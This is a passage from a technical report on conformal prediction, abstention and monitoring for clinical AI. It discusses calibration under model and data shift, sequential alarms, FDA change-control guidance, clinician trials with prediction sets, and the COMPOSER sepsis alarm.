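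Clustering had less effect on the threshold at which the device abstains. Average coverage stayed at its 95% target, and coverage in most divisions was between 93.2% and 96.5%. Clustering mainly makes results vary more from one calibration set to the next, which matters most when a hospital wants high confidence in its own limit.

A hospital that needs 299 error-free text outputs to support a 1% limit should likewise take them from 299 different patients. Using several notes from each patient would be faster but provide weaker evidence.

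### Changes that records alone can and cannot reveal

Without newly labelled cases, a hospital can correct for a different mix of patients if the relationship between records and correct answers is unchanged and its calibration set includes enough patients of each kind. It can correct for a change in how common diseases are if each disease still appears the same way in patients' records. It can account for repeated cases from the same patient by counting patients rather than cases. Each correction depends on the hospital being right about what has changed.

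New scanners and unfamiliar tissue are harder to correct for, because there may be no similar past cases. But they are often noticeable, because the system abstains more. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the answer rate fell from 32.4% to 11.5% on images from other devices. A hospital could notice this drop on the first day, but not the rise in the error rate among the answers, from 2.1% to 7.0%.

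A jump in abstentions doesn't show whether the remaining answers are safe. *The dashboard says "perfect"*, a study of systems that detect attacks on computer networks, calibrated models on one year's data and tested them on another's. The model calibrated on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data abstained on 84% of cases, far more than normal, and got 98% of the others right. The model calibrated on 2018 data and tested on 2017 data also abstained far more than normal, on 54% of cases, but it got only 42% of the others right, so it was dangerous to rely on.

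A changed definition can be impossible to detect from patient records and model outputs alone. When the hospital lowers its blood-pressure cut-off, its patients' records look the same as before, and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, so any check that uses only this information gives the same result before and after the change. Updates to the model raise separate problems, even when patients and definitions stay the same.

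A hospital can detect a change in how a diagnosis is defined only by checking the lists against new patients' correct diagnoses, and a small audit may still miss it. Suppose the hospital checks 100 new patients and raises an alarm if fewer than 83 of their lists contain the correct diagnosis. If coverage has fallen from 90% to 80%, the hospital will raise the alarm about three times in four. This assumes that the reviewers apply the new definition, because those who still used the old one would find nothing wrong.

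## Changes to the model after calibration, and monitoring in use

A hospital can lose its guarantee even when its patients and definitions stay the same. It calibrated its threshold on scores that depend on the model's version and settings, the wording of the prompt, and any documents the system adds to the prompt. If any of these changes, new scores may no longer be exchangeable with the calibration scores.

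### The same model at another temperature

Temperature, the number that divides a model's log-scores in temperature scaling, is also an everyday setting. Lower values make the model favour its most likely words more strongly. For the breathless patient, the model gave pneumonia 52%, pulmonary embolism 27% and heart failure 14%. Suppose asthma had the other 7%. The threshold kept every diagnosis with at least 12%, so the list had three entries. Changing the temperature keeps the four diagnoses in the same order but can change which ones are listed. Halving it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so heart failure falls to 5% and drops off the list. Doubling it takes square roots before rescaling, which raises asthma to 14% and adds it to the list.

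Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how changes in temperature and numerical precision affect coverage. Their October audit tested eight open models, each with at most about 7 billion parameters, on four sets of questions with fixed answer options. They ran each model in twelve settings, combining four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 with three levels of precision. Lowering the precision, called quantization, saves memory by storing the model's numbers in fewer bits.

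The main experiment tested every model at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit precision, and calibrated it at each of the twelve settings in turn. The target coverage was 90%, and the table shows the coverage averaged over the eight models.

| Questions | Calibrated at the same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
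| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, a hospital that calibrated at the wrong setting would on average have missed the right answer more than three times as often as expected. Mixing calibration cases from all twelve settings barely helped, giving coverage of 68.6%. At a low temperature, a right answer that isn't the model's top-ranked answer gets a very small probability, so a threshold calibrated at a higher temperature tends to exclude it.

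Coverage can also collapse when the temperature goes up. Qwen2.5-7B sorted more than 96% of the encyclopedia entries correctly, so a threshold calibrated at a low temperature accepted only answers with a probability close to 100%. At higher temperatures, even correct answers fell below that threshold. With the worst calibration settings, the model's coverage averaged 22% across the four temperatures at 4-bit precision, and most of its lists were empty. Frontier models are this accurate on many tasks, so they may fail in the same way. This failure is the less dangerous of the two because staff would notice empty lists.

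Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately at each setting and use the loosest of the twelve thresholds everywhere. Each list then includes every answer that the setting's own threshold would have included, so coverage is at least 90% at every setting. But the lists get longer. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have at most ten options, they averaged 8.9 answers instead of 7.1 across the four temperatures at 4-bit precision.

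The audit doesn't show how much coverage a frontier model would lose, because it tested small models that chose answers from fixed lists, and Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory that predicts the size or direction of the effect. Still, a change of setting can shift any model's scores, and a hospital that rents a closed model may not know what precision the vendor uses. Using the loosest threshold protects only against settings the hospital has already calibrated, which can't include a model the vendor hasn't released yet.

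### When the record already names a diagnosis

Other people's opinions in the prompt can have a similar effect. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, then added messages containing other participants' answers. When all the messages gave the same wrong answer, average coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It didn't fall when the answers differed or were all correct. The effect varied by model. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B but fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B.

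Weighting past cases to match new patients would not correct this, because the questions are the same. Including the misleading messages in calibration restored 90% coverage, but when Hu and Su combined the four models into one system, its lists grew from an average of 2.4 options to 3.1, out of a possible four.

A referral letter that names a diagnosis might influence a model in the same way. Hu and Su didn't test clinical records, and one letter is different from several unanimous messages, so the size of any effect is unknown. If a hospital calibrates on records that include such letters, its average coverage already reflects their influence. But coverage can be much lower than average for patients whose letters name the wrong diagnosis, and these patients most need an independent opinion. The hospital could check by measuring coverage separately for past patients whose final diagnosis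 differed from the one in the letter.

### New versions and long conversations

An update that makes the model's first answer right more often can also break a guarantee. Suppose the old version ranks the right diagnosis first for 700 of 1,000 patients and gives it at least 12% probability for another 200, so coverage is 90%. The new version ranks it first for 850 patients, but is so confident in its first answers that it gives the right diagnosis at least 12% probability for only 20 of the other 150, so coverage falls to 87%.

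Recalibrating a model after an update takes little work if its outputs are diagnoses. The hospital can run the new version on the same 500 past patients, whose final diagnoses are still valid, and calculate a new threshold. Free text takes much more work because the old labels apply to sentences that the old version wrote, so someone would have to label the new version's claims from scratch. In either case, choosing the best of several versions requires separate cases, just as choosing a prompt does.

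Conversations are harder because each output changes the next input. If a model's questions cover chest pain but not recent flights, the patient's replies will point towards a heart problem and may never mention a flight. Recorded consultations with physicians are therefore a poor calibration set, since they don't contain patients' replies to the model's questions.

Errors also accumulate over a conversation, as they do over the claims in a long answer, and one early mistake may cause several later ones. If the error rate were at most 1% at each of ten steps, the chance of any error would be at most 10%, even if the errors were dependent. But each step's limit would have to be calibrated on conversations that had reached that step with the same system.

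A simpler approach is to treat a whole conversation as one case and give it the score of its worst output. The usual rank argument then applies if the past conversations came from the same system and similar patients. A hospital would still need several hundred complete conversations, with a judgment on every output, and new ones after each update.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers come in

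A hospital that learns the right diagnosis for each patient can keep correcting its threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the error level used to build the lists. If the target is alpha and the level in use for patient t is alpha_t, the next patient's level is

alpha_(t+1) = alpha_t + γ × (alpha − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the list missed the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that the hospital chooses. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes later lists longer, and each hit raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the level stops drifting only when the lists miss 10% of the time.

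The guarantee needs no assumption about the patients or the model. If the level falls below zero, the list includes every diagnosis and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above one, the list is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates for T patients gives

|share of lists that missed − alpha| ≤ (max(alpha_1, 1 − alpha_1) + γ) / (γT).

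If the hospital starts at the 10% target, the right side is 91/T, so the miss rate is within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 patients and within 1 point after 10,000.

Like ordinary coverage, this guarantee is only an average, so it is weak for any one patient. A larger step size responds faster to a change but makes the lists less stable. Gibbs and Candès addressed this tradeoff in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) with a method that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked best. They derived limits on its performance over short periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that if nothing is changing, suitably shrinking steps let the threshold settle while preserving long-run coverage.

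The method controls how often its lists include the correct answer (coverage), not the error rate among answers that a clinic acts on unchecked. It maintains coverage by making the lists longer, so a serious fault in the model might show up only as lists that gradually become less useful.

### Raising an alarm

A hospital may prefer to stop using the system when something has changed. It could run a significance test every week, but repeated tests will eventually give a false alarm. A method based on betting avoids this problem.

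The hospital can monitor the miss rate with an imaginary bet that starts at $1 and wagers on each patient that the list will miss. The total doubles after a miss and shrinks to eight ninths after a hit. If the lists miss 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $100 is at most 1%. The hospital can therefore check the total after every patient and raise an alarm at $100. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 100 patients on average. If it rises to 36%, as in the average mismatch on MMLU-Pro, the alarm takes about 26.

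The hospital tests exchangeability directly by betting on where each new score ranks among all earlier scores, since every rank should be equally likely if the scores are exchangeable. It can also bet on quantities that don't require a diagnosis, such as the model's confidence or the length of the list. These bets give faster warnings but can't detect a change in how a diagnosis is defined.

Changes to the model are easier to detect than changes in patients. A hospital can run a fixed set of past cases through the system every night and compare the scores with those from the first run. Because the cases are the same, any difference beyond the model's normal random variation must come from a change to the system. If these scores stay the same while the alarm for new patients goes off, the cause is probably a change in the patients, their records or the definitions.

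### Right answers that arrive late or never

Both the adaptive threshold and the first alarm need the right diagnosis for each patient, which may take weeks to arrive. Suppose a clinic sees 50 patients a day, diagnoses take 30 days to confirm, and an update raises the miss rate from 10% to 36%. The clinic will have seen 1,500 patients before the first result comes back, and about 540 of their lists will have missed the right diagnosis, compared with 150 at the old rate.

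A hospital may never learn the correct diagnosis for some patients, and the model's output can determine which ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 breathless patients have a pulmonary embolism. The model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom have an embolism, and the hospital scans only those it flags. The scans reveal the 60 false alarms but none of the 10 missed cases. Unless those 10 patients return or die of a recognized embolism, the model will appear from the hospital's records to have found every case.

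Deferring to the model makes monitoring harder, because clinicians then see only the cases it refers to them. Those cases are harder than average, so the model's error rate on them is a poor guide to its error rate on the answers nobody checked. An adaptive threshold that learns only from the referred cases would fit those patients rather than the ones whose answers go unchecked.

To estimate the overall error rate, a clinic can review a random sample of the answers it would otherwise leave unchecked, as some prescribing pilots already do. If it reviews every doubtful case and a random 5% of the others, each case in that 5% should count as 20 in the estimate. For missed diagnoses, the review has to include whatever test would reveal the right answer, which may mean scanning some patients the model classified as healthy.

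A clinic with 100 unchecked answers a day that reviews a 5% sample needs about 60 days to collect the 299 error-free reviews that support a 1% limit. If the vendor replaces the model during that time, the clinic has to start again. The clinic can avoid some of the risk by running the new version alongside the old one for a while, without acting on the new version's outputs.

### Updates under a change control plan

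In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI as medical devices. Its current guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer applying to market a device include a plan for future changes. The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

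Recalibration would fit this format well. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, since replaced, FDA asked manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance. A manufacturer could commit to running each new model version on 1,000 recent cases, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. It would release the new version only if the upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered cases was below 2%, and otherwise keep the old version.

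Such a plan works only if the manufacturer knows that the model has changed. Many devices will rely on a general-purpose foundation model that another company controls. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product and asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

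Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that existing quality rules require new verification when a design changes, but generative AI's performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA discussion paper's suggestions for devices in use include repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of outputs and monitoring for declining performance. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

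## How clinicians act on prediction sets and abstentions

A prediction set can meet its coverage guarantee and still lead to the wrong treatment, because a clinician has to choose from the list. The patient's chance of a right decision is

coverage × P(clinician picks the right answer | listed) + (1 − coverage) × P(clinician finds it anyway | not listed).

Calibration controls only coverage, which is how often the list of diagnoses contains the right one. Suppose coverage is 90%, and a clinician picks the right diagnosis from 80% of the lists that contain it and finds it in 20% of the other cases. The clinician is then right for 74% of patients. Raising coverage to 95% makes the lists longer. If the clinician then picks correctly from only 75% of the lists that contain the right diagnosis, accuracy falls to about 72%.

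### Lay participants choosing from a list

The main experiments on prediction sets used lay participants and everyday tasks. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people. Participants identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, named the emotion in an online comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top-three lists. The same team later studied unequal benefits between groups. The last two columns give the accuracy gain from conformal sets, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

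| Task | Model's first answer right | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

These are substantial gains, and people benefited most when the set had a single answer. But in two of the three tasks, the model's first answer was right more often than the people choosing from its sets. In the emotion task, the model was right 67% of the time, while people with sets were right 59% of the time. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

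Zhang and colleagues gave a harder task to 599 lay participants in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They got 41% right without help, 63% with the model's first answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with prediction sets.

The sets' small advantage came from hard images. The researchers had distorted 12 of each person's 16 photographs with blur, frost or snow. When a distorted image was still easy for the model, every display contained the right label, but participants chose it about 90% of the time when they saw one answer and 80% when they saw a set. On the hard distorted images, sets did better than the top-ten lists, but participants were right only about half the time, although 90% of the sets contained the right label. The longest sets averaged 91 labels,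 and people who saw them did no better than people with no help.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined, whereas there is a clear rule for using calibrated probabilities. Suppose the model gives the breathless patient a 52% chance of pneumonia and a 27% chance of pulmonary embolism, and the clinician notices a swollen calf that the record doesn't mention. If that sign is four times as likely with an embolism as with pneumonia, the odds of embolism to pneumonia rise from 27:52 to 108:52, and embolism becomes the more likely of the two. A bare list of diagnoses gives the clinician no odds to update. A hospital could show probabilities next to the list, but the coverage guarantee wouldn't apply to them.

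### Forcing a choice from the list

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proposes requiring people to choose an answer from the prediction set. In its experiment, 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about ordinary images. Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who were encouraged to do so but could pick another label.

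They argue that a designer can control how often a set omits the right answer, but not how well people judge when to ignore the set. They compare requiring people to choose from the set to automated systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions. They acknowledge the objection that a person restricted in this way is certain to be wrong when the set omits the right answer.

The effect of restricting clinicians to the list depends on its coverage, or how often it includes the right diagnosis. In an invented example, clinicians who must choose from the list are right 90% of the time when it includes the diagnosis. Clinicians who can choose any diagnosis are right in 86% of those cases, because they sometimes reject a good list, but they also find the diagnosis in 40% of the cases where the list omits it.

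| Coverage | Must choose from the list | Free to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% right | 83.7% right |
| 80% | 72.0% right | 76.8% right |

Restricting users to the list helps while the guarantee holds but does harm after a shift that lowers coverage to 80%. It also stops clinicians from acting on the first sign of such a shift, which may be a patient whose disease isn't on the list. Specialists would probably recognize more unlisted diseases than lay participants recognize unlisted objects, so the case for restricting specialists is weaker. A hospital could instead let clinicians choose a diagnosis that isn't on the list if they give a reason, though this experiment didn't test that.

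### Overall accuracy and similar past cases

A hospital also has to decide what to tell clinicians about the model's reliability. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) advise against relying on an overall accuracy figure and recommend showing how the model performed on similar past cases. Their evidence is an experiment in which 272 lay people judged whether someone in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right in 80% of the cases. This is apparently the same experiment that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond Predictions*.

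| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The model's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Like overall accuracy, a marginal guarantee gives the same number for every patient, so showing it may not help clinicians decide which outputs to check.

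Information about individual cases can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues selected the model's errors so that in half of them its confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both misleadingly high. In those cases, showing confidence nearly tripled the odds that participants followed the wrong suggestion, compared with showing the suggestion alone, and showing accuracy for similar people nearly doubled them. When the figures were appropriately low, showing them reduced the odds by about 40% and 45%, respectively. Gurney and colleagues describe accuracy for similar people as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues' results support only a weaker claim, that it may mislead people less than confidence does, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Like thresholds for small groups, accuracy for similar people is also imprecise when there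 are few similar past cases.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

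Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice also got their first diagnosis right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

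Other studies found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the model's output, and 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians stayed as accurate when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. Harm depends on how often the model is wrong and how often people follow its errors. The pathology model was rarely wrong, whereas Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases.

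### When reassurance lowers vigilance

A certificate could make clinicians less likely to notice an error. The closest evidence comes from citations, which also suggest that someone has checked an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam questions, then saw answers from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, with their sources. They judged whether the sources supported the system's answers and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

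When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the apparent support at random, so the errors with apparent support may just have been more plausible.

Patients can be better off with less vigilant clinicians if the system makes fewer errors. Suppose an uncertified system is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians catch 60% of its errors. The remaining errors affect 4% of patients. If a certified system is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians catch only 10% of its errors because they trust the label, errors affect 1.8%. But if distribution shift raises the certified system's error rate to 8% and clinicians don't become more careful, errors affect 7.2% of patients, compared with 3.2% if clinicians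 had caught 60%.

Chanda and colleagues' counts also support the argument for deferring, because they imply that the system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians would have done better by accepting every answer than they did by choosing for themselves (82.6%). Similarly, in a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but the trial didn't show that they did better than AI alone.

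### What clinicians infer from an abstention

Simulations of abstention usually assume that when a model declines to answer, clinicians decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

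All participants began with three cases without AI. One group then saw all of the model's predictions, including wrong ones. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions with predictions the system would withhold.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
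| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed many more needed treatments. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood an abstention did not indicate whether a condition was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may nevertheless have taken it to mean that the condition was absent, or may have thought more readily of the conditions the model did name.

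An abstention can be evidence that a patient has the disease, so clinicians who treat it as a negative result can undertreat the patients about whom the model is most uncertain. Suppose 14 of 100 patients have pneumonia. The model flags 10 patients, 9 of whom have it, and clears 80, one of whom has it. It abstains on the other 10, 4 of whom have it. An abstention therefore raises the probability of pneumonia from 14% to 40%.

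Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change. The system used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so it caught every wrong one, which no real system could do.

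### Fewer cases, but harder ones

Cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, even participants without help were slower and less accurate on items for which the model would have produced a large prediction set. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* describes a method that shortens prediction sets by handing some cases to a person, which may leave people with the hardest cases.

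When a model answers the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to clinicians, the share of their time it saves is smaller than its answer rate. Suppose a clinic has 700 easy cases that take 2 minutes each and 300 hard ones that take 6. If the model answers all the easy ones, its answer rate is 70%, but the clinicians' work falls from 3,200 minutes to 1,800, or by 44%. A manager who cut staff time by 70% would leave the clinicians with almost twice as much work as they could do.

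Abstention messages may make cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated case difficulty at 1.17 on average without AI and 1.27 when the model withheld predictions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and fixed their own error after a correct suggestion in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

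### Specialists with certified frontier models

None of these trials gave specialists a conformal set or a certified output from a current frontier model. The prediction-set experiments used lay participants or everyday images, while the trials with physicians used uncertified advice, often from older models. Nearly all the tasks were written cases, exam questions or stored images. Cresswell et al. and Behzad et al. also told participants the right answer after every decision. That feedback lets people learn when to trust a model, but clinicians often get it weeks later or never.

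Clinicians' responses to a system's errors are harder to study when those errors are rare. If a certified model is wrong in 1% of cases, researchers would need about 20,000 decisions to see how specialists respond to 200 errors. They can plant errors instead, but specialists who notice mistakes in half of the cases may become more suspicious than those who see them in 1%. Trials with planted errors may therefore underestimate how readily clinicians would accept a rare mistake from a system they have learned to trust.

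## What deployments in hospitals and prescribing have shown

Some systems are already in daily use with patients. Emergency departments in San Diego use a sepsis alarm that contains a conformal test, but staff make every treatment decision. Utah allows AI services to renew or issue some prescriptions, and physicians check fewer prescriptions as a service meets agreed benchmarks.

### A sepsis alarm that declines unfamiliar patients

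Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, which is designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. COMPOSER is a small neural network, not a language model. Every hour, it calculates a risk score from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

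The conformal test comes before the risk score. It compares the patient's data with two reference sets from the training data, one of hours with sepsis and one of hours without.

1. Summarize the data. The network turns the patient's latest measurements into a short list of numbers, as it did for every example in the reference sets.
2. Compare them with each set. The nonconformity score is minus the sum of the similarities between the new list and those in the set, so unusual data score high. The p-value is the share of examples in the set that score at least as high as the new data.
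3. Accept or decline. If the p-value is above 0.05 for either set, COMPOSER calculates a risk score. Otherwise it labels the hour "indeterminate".

Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 septic and 200 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new data, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.20, so COMPOSER calculates a score. If the counts are 30 and 10, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.01, so it does not calculate one.

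Passing the test shows that a patient's data resemble the reference set, but it does not guarantee that the sepsis prediction is right. A patient in the early hours of sepsis may look just like hundreds of healthy patients in that set, pass easily and get a low risk score.

The 0.05 isn't a guaranteed rate of declined cases either, because new patients aren't exchangeable with the septic set. Shashikumar and colleagues chose its examples by how many measurements were missing and how far off the model's risk scores were, using the cut-offs that gave the best detection. If the set were a random sample of septic hours, only about 5% of new septic hours would fail the comparison with it, and at most that many could fail both comparisons.

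The validation used records of 515,720 patients from UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, including the San Diego patients used for training. COMPOSER declined to make a prediction for about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic ones. Across the six patient groups, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had no prediction for any of their septic hours. The AUROC in these groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.953.

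In Emory's intensive-care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the conformal test with reductions of this size. But COMPOSER also has a layer that gives old measurements less weight, which the plain network lacks, so the reduction can't be attributed to the conformal test alone. Running COMPOSER on the same patients with only the conformal test switched off would better isolate the test's effect. The share of alarms that were correct barely differed, at 24.3% and 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly sevenfold drop in false alarms unless COMPOSER also raised far fewer correct ones.

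Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate hour differently from a low score. If staff treat the two alike, they may assume the patient is well when the model has abstained, as clinicians may have done in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

### Fewer deaths than expected at one of two hospitals

UC San Diego Health turned on COMPOSER's sepsis alerts in two emergency departments in December 2022. The alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to tell a physician. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the alerts began and 1,152 from the five months after.

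In the later period, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital, down from 10.3% before. A statistical model predicted that without COMPOSER the rate would have risen to 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The model used earlier trends, the season, how busy the departments were and how ill the patients were. Boussina and colleagues estimate that COMPOSER reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points and prevented 22 deaths in five months.

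More than half of that estimate depends on the rise that the model predicted. The raw difference between the two periods is 0.8 points, or about 9 deaths, which chance alone could easily produce. The prediction may well be right, since more patients die of sepsis in winter and the later period began in December.

The fall in mortality was statistically significant at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, but not at the specialist referral hospital. The study wasn't randomized, and both departments adopted the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Staff had also spent about six months preparing, with surveys and training sessions, which could have made them watch more closely for sepsis even without the software.

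Some other results are consistent with a real benefit. Patients received the full set of recommended early treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses chose "Will notify MD immediately" in over half of all cases. Patients whose nurses chose this option got antibiotics sooner, though nurses may have chosen it for the patients who looked most ill. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

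The study also didn't test a version of COMPOSER without the conformal test, so it can't show whether declining to make predictions for unfamiliar patients saved any lives. It doesn't support deferring to the model either, because only about 20% of emergency-department alarms at the alert threshold used had been correct in the earlier validation, and the system depended on nurses and physicians to dismiss the rest. COMPOSER is an example of advice (A1 on Liu and Liu's scale) with a conformal component.

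### A language model for the doubtful scores

COMPOSER uses structured data and can't read clinical notes, which may show that a fast pulse comes from a panic attack or a bleeding ulcer. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to read the notes. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023 that is far less capable than today's models, and ran it within the hospital's secure systems.

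In the combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, a risk score above 0.75 raises an alarm as before. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection. It searches three times for each sign and uses the majority answer. A separate calculator then ranks 19 conditions by how well they fit the signs. The alarm sounds if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

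The researchers chose the range from 0.5 to 0.75 because few alarms in it were correct. They did not use a calibrated abstention rule to set it. Neither the range nor the language model's answers come with a limit on the error rate.

The researchers tested the system on past records and then in silent mode, in which it ran on live data but showed staff nothing. These are the results for the 754 emergency visits in silent mode:

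| System | Septic patients detected | Alarms that were correct | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| With a language model and a simpler sepsis calculator | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| With a language model and the ranking of 19 conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

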